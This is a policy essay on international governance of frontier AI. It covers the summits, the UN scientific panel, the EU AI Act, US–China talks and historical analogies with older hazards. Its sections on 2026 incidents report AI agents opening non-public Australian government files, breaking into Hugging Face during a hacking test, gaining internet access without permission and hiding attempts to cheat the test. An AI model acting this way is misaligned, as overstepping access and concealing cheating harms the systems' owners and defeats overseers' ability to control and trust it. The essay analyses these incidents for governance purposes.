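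Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed a non-binding declaration that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. It was the first such text on frontier AI that both powers accepted, nine years after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made the danger widely known. In Seoul the next year, 16 companies promised to set limits on risk and not to release models that exceeded them.

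The summits then moved away from safety. The 2025 Paris meeting replaced "safety" with "action" in its title, and many attendees thought it resembled a trade show, according to Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026). India hosted the next summit in February 2026. Safety returned at a special summit in Barbados on 23 November, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to create a framework for managing AI risks by next year, with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). Guterres is about to leave office (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*), so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

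The Bletchley meeting also led several governments to set up AI safety institutes, which test models for dangerous abilities. Ten members, including the European Union, formed a network in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and run joint tests. China does not belong to it. The institutes generally test what companies let them test, and their resources vary widely. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, puts the British institute's annual budget at almost $90 million and its American counterpart's at $15 million. American developers released 59 notable models last year, while British developers released one.

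UN member states agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments, companies and others. The General Assembly established both in August 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI*. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. The panel first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than two years after governments agreed to create it. The equivalent panel on antimicrobial resistance still did not exist seven years after experts recommended it.

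The AI panel's reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and they leave out military uses. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's main warning to governments is that they need evidence to act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for the developing countries, argues that the panel needs both freedom from governments and their political support, and that similar bodies have declined when they lost either.

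That support is uncertain. In late November 2026, a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussing civilian AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports 42. The draft also opposes a monopoly of AI by a few companies and states and calls for wider access to the technology, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

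The vote is a poor measure of support for the panel. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural, and the European Union complained that the draft pre-empted a separate UN process. Mexico voted in favour but asked everyone to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second dialogue. The full assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

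Binding rules exist on a smaller scale. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature. It requires ratifying states to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not single out frontier models, and it largely exempts national security. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), eleven states from outside the Council helped to negotiate it. Five were Latin American, the rest were rich countries, and none were African.

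The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Act applies to American and Chinese companies that offer models in the EU, much as the FCC's disposal rule applies to foreign satellites that serve American customers. Schwab and colleagues surveyed the rules of 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own and found that only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

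The newest arrangement involves only the United States and China. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about AI, which the American government now calls "super intelligence", and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House promised that the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that it had begun. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The incident channel was still a plan (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026).

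China is also building its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which started in July with 29 signatory countries (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). So far it seems to focus more on access to the technology than on preventing accidents.

### Who performs which function

The table applies the six functions from the first section to these arrangements. A dash means that the arrangement does not perform the function.

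| | Assess | Set rules | Monitor | Enforce | Respond | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| UN global dialogue | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| AI summits | – | Voluntary pledges | – | – | – | – |
| Network of institutes | Joint tests | – | – | – | – | – |
| G7 and OECD | Some studies | Voluntary code | Companies' own reports | – | – | – |
| Council of Europe treaty | – | Binding on states that ratify | Governments' own reports | – | – | – |
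| EU AI Act | Yes | Binding in the EU market | Yes | Fines | Can order a model off the EU market | – |
| US–China channel | – | – | – | – | Planned warnings | – |

Assessment is the only function with a body that acts for the whole world. The UN panel now gives governments without AI experts a common source to consult, which they lacked in 2019. All worldwide rules are voluntary, and no international body checks whether developers follow them. None of these bodies can stop a dangerous project outside the EU market.

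The Security Council could in theory order states to act on AI, as it did on terrorism and weapons in Resolution 1540. But at its meeting on AI in September 2026, the American representative opposed global governance of AI and transferring responsibility to international organisations, while China's called for limits and close cooperation, according to CNews. Both countries have a veto. In November Trump repeated that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The article also describes an understanding between Trump and Xi that people must always take part in military decisions involving AI. Neither government put this in a written statement.

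No international money is set aside for prevention or for victims. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI, but it would help developing countries build computing infrastructure and skills.

National rules fill few of these gaps. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions are binding. Four in five of the responsible agencies received their mandates before general-purpose AI became a subject of regulation, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models can act on what they find. The prohibitions mostly concern what people do with an AI system, so the authorities can act only after someone misuses it.

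### Who had to tell Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. The Australian government learned of this in September, but the dates do not show when OpenAI noticed. If OpenAI noticed only in September, its monitoring was weak, and if it noticed in June, it kept the matter to itself until September. In neither case would it clearly have broken a duty to report.

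Australian law requires an agency to tell the privacy regulator and the people affected if a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm. An agency that has not detected the breach cannot do this, and the law places no matching duty on the outsider who got in. Lawmakers wrote such rules with criminals in mind, and nobody expects criminals to report their own intrusions. An AI company whose agent breaches a system differs from a criminal because it has an address and a reputation, and it keeps detailed records of what its agent did.

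OpenAI is American, but no US federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. Delo reports that a bill to require this has stalled in Congress. The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House that September commits the companies to finding and fixing security problems, but it sets no deadline and does not require them to notify a regulator. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report such incidents, but it has no regulatory powers.

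California's law came closer, giving large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. The definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so opening some files would probably not qualify. Schwab and colleagues also cite a study that found that the law does not require developers to report near misses and has no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to qualify. A report to California would have reached Canberra only if a California official had decided to pass it on.

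The EU's rules would have helped little more. Under the AI Act, serious incidents include deaths, damage to critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. Reports of them go to European authorities, which the Act does not require to warn governments outside the Union. The Act's duties also apply to models on the EU market, so it is arguable whether they cover a model still in testing.

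A duty between the two governments is easier to argue for. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, because Albania must have known they were there. By analogy, a government that knows a company on its territory is intruding on another state's computers may have to warn that state. But the duty depends on knowledge, and American law did not require OpenAI to inform Washington. The gap was therefore in reporting from the company to its own government. An American official who knew of the intrusion could have told Canberra the same day, since Australia and the United States are close allies whose intelligence agencies are in constant contact.

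No international body had a role either. Australia and the United States both belong to the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention, which requires its parties to outlaw intentional unauthorised access to computers and help one another investigate it. It is unclear whose intention counts when an agent does something its developer did not ask for. The convention lets a state share information without being asked, but does not require it to. The OECD's database of AI incidents is compiled from news reports, so it includes only incidents that journalists have already covered. Both countries also belong to the network of safety institutes, which compares tests and does not take reports. The planned US–China channel would not have included Australia.

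A country that finds an unusual outbreak of disease must notify WHO within 24 hours of deciding that it may be an international emergency, and the IAEA's warning treaty imposes a similar duty after a nuclear accident. The harm in Australia was not comparable to either, and a rule modelled on those treaties might reasonably exclude so small an event, but nobody outside OpenAI could judge its size until somebody reported it. Delay matters more as attacks become faster. A Microsoft executive told the Security Council in November that the median time between the discovery of a security weakness and a working attack was under 24 hours, according to EconoTimes.

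### What the UN could do about the summer's larger incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test of their hacking abilities. The UN panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a software tool that OpenAI had not designed for that purpose. The agents gained access to the internet without permission and hid their attempts to cheat on the test.

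Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* explains that the brief distinguishes two kinds of failure. A system that gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge usually improves as it becomes more capable, but one that pursues a goal its user did not intend may become worse because it plans better. The panel placed the Hugging Face agents in the second group and said that eventually stopping them did not guarantee that people could reliably control such agents. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* says the panel treats the problem as one of collective security, since a failure in one company's system can quickly spread across borders.

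The panel published an analysis that every government could use about two months after the disclosure, which was quick for an international body. It could do no more than that, because it has no power to demand a company's records or suspend a test. Guterres encouraged experts from the AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, but they are free to decline.

Some governments concluded that assessment was not enough. On the same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control" and indicated that it needed an independent supervisory body. Guterres drew attention to a call for states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models reach dangerous levels of capability. The declaration did not create such an institution, and neither the United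 States nor China had to respond to it.

Public authorities also have a monitoring problem. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases in which agents took unsanctioned action during ten of its evaluation runs. The institute and two developers published accounts of such events in July, and each time the organisation that ran the test decided what to disclose.

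### Is a workable system forming?

States have asked the UN panel to assess AI but have given it no powers. They have split rule-making among the G7, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the EU. No international body is responsible for preventing a developer from building a dangerous model, or for preventing that model from acting beyond its developer's control. Frontier AI therefore still meets the definition of an orphan risk. The EU comes closest to being its owner, but the EU's powers cover only its own market.

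Some scholars are fairly relaxed about this. In a 2025 book that Chesterman reviews, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas treats AI governance as a regime complex whose overlapping bodies can try different approaches and learn from one another. A practitioner whose work Schwab and colleagues summarise expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments become shared tests and common standards, and customers eventually demand compliance routinely. Orbital debris rules developed roughly this way, starting as an engineers' guideline and becoming a licence condition. EU requirements might also spread. Some lawyers argue that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so companies that sign the code may follow it everywhere because building a separate model for each market is expensive.

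Others doubt that these measures will be enough, even together. A rival argument is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving Europeans full documentation and everyone else the minimum. Chesterman points out that, by a UN count in 2024, only the G7 countries were party to all seven of the main international initiatives on AI, and about a hundred states were party to none. He also thinks that talk of what "we" should do hides the question of who holds power, since a few private companies decide what to build and when to release it. He was principal researcher for the UN body that produced the count, so he has some stake in the subject.

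The London institute Chatham House is even more pessimistic, according to a summary by Schwab and colleagues. It considers meaningful coordination impossible while private firms hold the data on what their models can do, great-power rivalry rules out binding commitments, and international institutions cannot enforce anything. It expects this to change only after a cross-border crisis, and only where governments can build on an existing institution.

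The events of 2026 fit the doubters' account better. They were a limited test of the theory that practice will become rules, because companies had strong reasons to show that voluntary reporting worked. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and outsiders learned a great deal from it. But Australia waited until September, and the American government responded to a summer of incidents with an accord that imposed no duty to report. However, the incidents may not have been serious enough to be the crisis Chatham House has in mind, and the dialogue between Washington and Beijing would have seemed unlikely a year earlier.

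The incident channel could show fairly soon whether more is possible, if the two governments have information to send through it. Delo argues that neither can count on getting that information. Washington has no legal right to it. Beijing has plenty of power over its companies, but it divides AI supervision among the internet regulator, two ministries, the state planning commission and other agencies. Some of these lack the technical skill to judge a frontier model, and many of the experts who have it work in private institutes that cannot demand access to one. China has sent officials into its laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models, which is more than the United States requires of its own companies.

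## What the cases predict for frontier AI

Frontier AI meets the same definition as the five older hazards, so their dates give a rough idea of how long governments might take to find it an international owner. The numbers in brackets in the table are the years from the first warning to each step. Geoengineering has two rows because governments have dealt with adding iron to the sea and particles to the stratosphere on different timetables.

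### The lags side by side

| | Warning | First non-binding text | First binding text | Entry into force | Form of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space debris | 1978 | 2002 (24) | None | None after 48 years | A UN committee covers the subject but cannot impose rules |
| Antimicrobial resistance | 1998 | 1998 (0) | None | None after 28 years | Split among four agencies |
| Gain-of-function research | 2001 | 2010 (9) | None | None after 25 years | Falls between health and weapons bodies |
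| High-seas biodiversity | 2004 | 2011 (7) | 2023 (19) | 2026 (22) | Split by activity, with no body for genetic resources |
| Solar geoengineering | 2006 | 2010 (4) | None | None after 20 years | Several bodies cover its effects, none the activity |
| Ocean fertilisation | 2007 | 2007 (0) | 2013 (6) | None after 19 years | Two treaties each cover part |
| Frontier AI | 2014 | 2023 (9) | None | None after 12 years | No mandate for prevention |

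Two of the entries marked "None" are debatable because the Pandemic Agreement and the Council of Europe's AI treaty touch on the hazards in question without addressing them specifically. If the AI treaty counts, AI went from its first non-binding text to a binding one in a single year, faster than any other hazard in the table.

AI took nine years to get from warning to first non-binding text, which is unremarkable. The other six rows (24, 0, 9, 7, 4 and 0 years) average 7.3 years, or four years excluding space debris.

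The later steps are harder to forecast because only high-seas biodiversity has completed them. The General Assembly set up its working group in November 2004, and the treaty entered into force a little over 21 years later, in January 2026. The nearest equivalent of that working group for AI is the Bletchley summit of November 2023. On the same schedule, an AI treaty would enter into force in 2045.

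That figure deserves little weight because it rests on one treaty and on the choice of starting year. Counting from 2014, when Bostrom's book appeared, gives 2036. The ozone convention took 14 years to enter into force, which gives 2028 or 2037, depending on the starting year. Space debris still has no treaty after 48 years, so that case gives no date before 2062.

A forecast based on a finished treaty is also too optimistic, because it ignores the hazards that still have none. At least 21 years have passed since the warning for four of the five older hazards, and only one of those four has a treaty in force. Adding nuclear accidents, ozone loss and asteroids raises the count to three of seven. If AI followed the same pattern, a treaty in force by 2045 would be slightly less likely than not.

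Of the 22 years, governments spent 13 deciding to hold a treaty conference, which the General Assembly convened in December 2017, and about eight writing the treaty and bringing it into force. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) report in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. If governments decided in 2027 to negotiate an AI treaty, these two precedents suggest it would enter into force between 2035 and 2038. Governments have not decided to negotiate one, and the cases give little indication of when they might.

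### Five predictions and how they have fared

The histories are a better guide to the order of events than to their dates. They suggest five predictions:

1. Voluntary rules and expert panels come before binding rules.
2. Partial owners act only on their own part of the hazard.
3. The most capable states stay out of new arrangements or block them.
4. Private actors move before the rules do.
5. A new body has to leave the existing ones intact.

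Voluntary texts on frontier AI did come first, in 2023. The expert panel took longer. Canada and France proposed one in 2018, and Cihon and colleagues recount that the United States vetoed the idea at the G7 in 2019, after which the talks moved to the OECD. The UN's panel began work in 2026, eight years after the proposal. The European Union is the exception. It was able to adopt binding rules within a year of Bletchley because, unlike any worldwide body, it can pass laws for its members.

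Even in the voluntary texts, governments ask less of companies than of themselves. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed to making their digital laws comply with international law but, as Chesterman points out, merely called on technology companies to respect human rights.

International bodies responsible for part of a risk have kept to that part, as the Council of Europe did with human rights. Parties to the treaty on conventional weapons have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing any rules. By 2020 the UN agencies for labour, shipping and aviation had all begun some work on AI, according to Cihon and colleagues, and governments were updating a road traffic convention to allow for driverless cars. None of this work covers a model that acts beyond its developer's control. The biodiversity convention's decision on geoengineering shows that a body with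 a broad enough mandate can go further. For AI that body would be the UN General Assembly, which has so far created a panel and a yearly dialogue.

The record on capable states is mixed. The United States voted against appointing the UN panel and opposes global regulation, and China does not belong to the network of safety institutes. Chesterman observes that in the talks on autonomous weapons, willingness to accept even non-binding commitments "tended to vary inversely with capacity to deploy such systems". But both countries signed the Bletchley declaration, and in November 2026 they began a dialogue with each other. The closest parallel is the space agencies' debris committee, where rival powers also cooperated without a treaty.

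Private actors have moved first, since the Hugging Face attack came before the United States had any federal duty to report one. But unlike the firms that sold cooling credits or planned to sell plankton blooms, some AI companies asked for an international owner. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), three of OpenAI's founders proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for "superintelligence efforts" in spring 2023, months before Bletchley. The value of such requests is open to doubt. Chesterman thinks technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing any specific proposal.

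Nobody can properly test the prediction about existing bodies yet, because governments have not drafted plans for a new body with power over AI developers. Their statements so far fit it. The Bletchley declaration promised cooperation through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives". Even *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which calls for an authoritative framework with the UN at its core, recommends building it by integrating existing resources. A new AI body might still have an easier start than the High Seas Treaty's COP, because no international body controls the development of AI models the way fisheries bodies control fishing.

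### Whose effort decides the outcome

In economics, a public good is something that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can use without leaving less for others, such as clean air. A government can fund public goods through taxes, but there is no world government to fund global ones. In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett (2007) sorted global public goods by whose effort determines the supply. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, reproduced his scheme and applied it to AI.

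Barrett put asteroid defence and geoengineering under single best effort, drug resistance under weakest link, ozone protection under aggregate effort, and bans on biotechnology research under mutual restraint. The other placements below follow his reasoning.

| Type | The outcome depends on | Older hazards | Frontier AI | What governments must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or coalition | Deflecting an asteroid; removing a derelict satellite | Discovering how to keep AI systems under control | What to do and who pays |
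| Weakest link | The least careful participant | Preventing drug resistance; laboratory safety | Keeping dangerous systems contained | Minimum standards for everyone |
| Aggregate effort | The sum of everyone's efforts | Ozone; limiting new debris; high-seas fish stocks | Pooling reports of incidents | Each country's share, with help for poorer ones |
| Mutual restraint | Everyone holding back | Anti-satellite tests; dangerous experiments on pathogens | Not racing to build systems that nobody can control | What nobody may do |

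Single-best-effort goods are the easiest to supply, because one rich country may find it worthwhile to pay for everyone. Agreements on weakest-link, aggregate-effort and mutual-restraint goods are usually hard to enforce. A fifth type, coordination, covers common standards such as the measurement of time, which countries follow without enforcement because they gain by doing the same thing as others. Shared methods for testing AI models are close to this type, which may be why the safety institutes have made some progress on them.

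One hazard can belong to several types, depending on the outcome people want. Cooling the planet is a single-best-effort good for a country that wants it cooler, but preventing the cooling requires mutual restraint, which is why Weitzman's free driver is so hard to stop.

The problems AI poses divide in a similar way. AI Impacts classed the technical problem of controlling very advanced AI as a single best effort, since one laboratory's solution could serve everybody. It expected that some government would make a substantial attempt to solve it if there were no race. It classed avoiding a race, and not seizing the benefits for one country, as mutual restraint. Its scenario had governments leading AI development, but companies lead it today, so a government that agreed to restraint would also have to impose it on its own firms.

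*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) raises a difficulty with the optimistic part of this. Some safety work also makes models more capable, and some safety measures may need very capable models. A developer or government may therefore keep a safety method to itself for fear of helping a rival. The method then becomes what economists call a club good, which many could use at no extra cost but its owner can withhold. The paper also describes leading states as a possible "privileged group", with enough resources and enough at stake to supply safety whatever others do. The United States could set strict standards for its own sake and protect everyone else too. But if each great power acts alone, competition between them may undo part of the benefit.

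The weakest-link problem grows as more developers reach the frontier. If a dangerous system escapes from the least careful laboratory, the other laboratories' precautions do not help. The usual remedy is a minimum standard with help for those who cannot meet it. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that a group of scientists from East and West called for an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together and eventually audit their rules.

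Mutual restraint requires no fund, only confidence that others are also holding back, and it has sometimes worked without an enforcer. Nuclear powers have fought non-nuclear states several times since 1945, but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war in that time. AI Impacts attributes this restraint partly to a taboo that grew out of a shared understanding of the danger. Governments do not yet share such an understanding of AI.

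Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book, objects that Barrett stretches the idea of a public good to cover human rights and a ban on therapeutic cloning. Anomaly thinks the idea works when everyone can recognise the outcome as a benefit, whatever their moral commitments. Preventing an AI catastrophe meets that condition, but slowing AI development does not, because governments that hope to use AI against poverty or disease would count the delay as a loss. Proposals that describe all of AI governance as a public good overlook this distinction and so give up the reason for expecting governments to cooperate.

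### What could make AI faster or slower

The older cases are a poor guide where AI differs from them, and there are at least four large differences.

AI changes faster than satellites or fishing fleets. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that rapid progress may make it hard to establish reliable standards. A definition of the most dangerous models could be out of date before sixty countries had ratified it. Cihon and colleagues add that during a long negotiation, the leading actors can turn their own practice into the norm.

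Speed might also help by bringing a shock sooner. Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis, citing the world wars and the bombing of Hiroshima. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites historians' work on the years from 1944 to 1951, when great powers seriously discussed placing atomic energy under an international authority. That opportunity lasted only a few years. The Soviet Union rejected the American proposal, the Baruch Plan, apparently because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead.

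The small number of developers can make agreement faster but a central institution harder to create. In the trade talks that Cihon and colleagues compare, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent tariff cut in 1947, while 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut in the round that began in 1986. But they also warn that central institutions for new technologies are hard to create when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments. Both are true of AI. A deal among the leading powers is therefore much more likely to come quickly than a treaty open to everyone.

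The supply of advanced chips is concentrated too, which is the best reason to think that AI could follow the ozone precedent. Hatz reviews proposals to control chips much as governments control uranium. Under one, "Chips for Peace", members would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI, and jointly restrict the supply of chips to countries outside the arrangement. This is close to the Montreal Protocol's treatment of CFCs, and it would give countries a reason to join.

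Controls on chips have limits that controls on CFC trade did not. Inspectors can't detect chips by their radiation, as they can uranium. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work, others can copy and run the model without the chips that trained it. The leverage from chip controls also depends on a few governments. According to Chesterman, the Biden administration issued controls on the weights of certain models in January 2025, but its successor declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, while keeping controls on advanced chips. Excluded countries would object that the arrangement divides the world into haves and have-nots, as critics of the nuclear regime have long done.

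The strongest reason to expect delay is that frontier AI has commercial and military value. Unlike the makers of CFCs, AI companies have no substitute to sell, and armed forces want their products. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense and the developer Anthropic argued publicly over Anthropic's request that the military not use its model Claude for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. A treaty that covered only civilian AI would leave out some of the most important uses of the same models, but armed forces are the users least likely to accept inspection.

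### One organisation or many

If governments do act, they could create a single organisation for AI or rely on the overlapping institutions that already exist. Cihon and colleagues examined this choice using the history of trade, environmental and security institutions.

A central body has more influence than several separate ones. The World Trade Organization is so powerful that environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental treaties have no central body and have sometimes worked against one another. For decades the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, until its parties amended it. Attending one body's meetings also costs less, which matters to governments and campaigners who cannot send someone to the meetings of many bodies.

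The drawbacks are that a central body takes years to create, may not adapt once it exists, and gives lobbyists one place to apply pressure. If it failed publicly, it could discredit better proposals for years. It also has to choose between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that an American president could join without the Senate's consent, and the United States later left anyway. Cihon and colleagues think a central AI body would probably have to "restrict membership to have teeth, or lose its teeth to have wide participation".

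A fragmented system lets governments choose the forum that suits them. Rich countries moved intellectual property from one UN body to another and then into the trade system, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines used the same tactic to get a ban, leaving a stalled forum to negotiate a new treaty elsewhere. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be valuable but that a badly designed one would be worse than fragmentation, because states might be stuck with it.

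The Carnegie Endowment's paper argues that AI governance will probably be fragmented, because building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and protecting collective security require different members and different kinds of institution. Progress can begin without a treaty, and a government that refuses one arrangement may accept another. The paper acknowledges that such systems leave gaps when nobody coordinates them, and that rivals such as China and the United States may set up competing bodies.

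Cihon and colleagues proposed judging a fragmented system by whether its rules conflict, whether its members coordinate, and whether it fills gaps on its own. By late 2026 there was little conflict, mainly because there were few binding rules. There was some coordination, such as the institutes' joint tests. But there was still no clear international law on high-level machine intelligence, the gap they identified in 2020. Six years may be too short a trial, since the separate trade agreements took decades to combine into the World Trade Organization, but the hazard from frontier AI may develop within a few years.

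The design of an international body may matter more than whether it is the only one. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five security arrangements in *Governing dual-use technologies*: the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms, the chemical weapons organisation, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate export controls.

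Wasil and colleagues mainly found that an agreement needs a way to check compliance. A member of the chemical weapons treaty can demand an inspection of another member at short notice, and the other cannot refuse. The Soviet weapons programme went undetected under the biological convention, which has no inspections. They also found that consensus rules let one state stop an institution from adapting, as Russia has done by blocking updates to the Wassenaar export lists. The IAEA avoids this by giving 13 of the 35 seats on its board to states with advanced nuclear technology and letting the members elect the rest. A similar board for AI could guarantee seats to the United States and China without giving either a veto.

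Inspection works only while states allow it. Russia stopped American inspections under New START in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine. Iran began reducing its compliance with the 2015 nuclear deal after the United States withdrew and reimposed sanctions. The IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation can report a violation to the Security Council, but a permanent member can veto any action, as Russia did over Syria. Wasil and colleagues therefore ask what an AI institution could do on its own authority. The five earlier cases include few examples of institutions with such authority, and the best may be the conference of the parties to the high seas treaty.

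### How far the comparison can be trusted

The five hazards appear in these comparisons because they lacked an owner, so the long lags in finding one are partly a result of the selection. A new infectious disease goes to WHO as soon as doctors recognise it, so nobody counts it as a risk without an owner. A fair sample would include many such cases, and the average lag would be much shorter.

As a partial check, the three quick cases show that most of the five predictions are not specific to orphan risks. Voluntary texts also came first for nuclear accidents, ozone and asteroids. The IAEA acted as a partial owner, companies sold CFCs long before any rules existed, and the new arrangements for ozone and asteroids grew out of existing UN bodies. AI's record on these points therefore shows that it is an ordinary international problem, but does not show that it will be a slow one.

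Only the prediction about capable states separates the quick cases from the others reasonably well. The countries that mattered most took part in all three quick cases. In the others, Russia and the United States are outside the High Seas Treaty, the United States resisted both attempts to assess solar geoengineering on the sponsors' terms, and Russia has repeatedly held up the weapons convention. Drug resistance fits less well, because its main obstacle has been money. If the pattern is real, the dialogue between the United States and China is a better guide to AI's prospects than the number of summits or declarations.

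The pattern could also be a coincidence. There are 56 ways to pick three hazards out of eight, so a feature that three of them share by luck has a 1 in 56 chance of matching the three quick ones. A researcher who tried thirty such features would have about a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one perfect match (1 − (55/56)³⁰). Eight hazards are too few to rule this out. The cases are also not independent, because negotiators often copy earlier treaties and the same few governments take part in every negotiation.

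People can also choose an analogy to suit their conclusion, citing ozone if they want a treaty, space debris if they want licences, and solar geoengineering if they want neither. Hatz's review covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, the most popular comparison. Critics of this comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, that it is hard to detect because it is mostly software, that private companies lead it, and that governments do not agree on its dangers. Some of the works she reviews concede that history happened only once, so we cannot see what would have happened otherwise.

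Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, because most of these authors do not use it as a blueprint. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe rivalry between states. Others use it as a warning. Differences between the technologies can then be informative, because explaining why an IAEA for AI would struggle helps identify what an AI body needs. Past bold proposals, such as international control of uranium, also make it easier to discuss bold ones now.

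Her defence supports using the five hazards as warnings more than as forecasts. We can reasonably learn from the high seas that a clause protecting existing bodies can leave a new one with little power, or from the London Protocol that an amendment may wait more than a decade for ratifications. Neither lesson requires AI to resemble the earlier hazard, but the date of 2045 depends on a close resemblance. Even a close match may not last. Hatz notes that early studies compared AI mostly with the discovery of fission in the 1930s and 1940s, while recent ones look to the later regulation of reactors and weapons, and she suggests that the most relevant precedent may change faster than researchers can study it.
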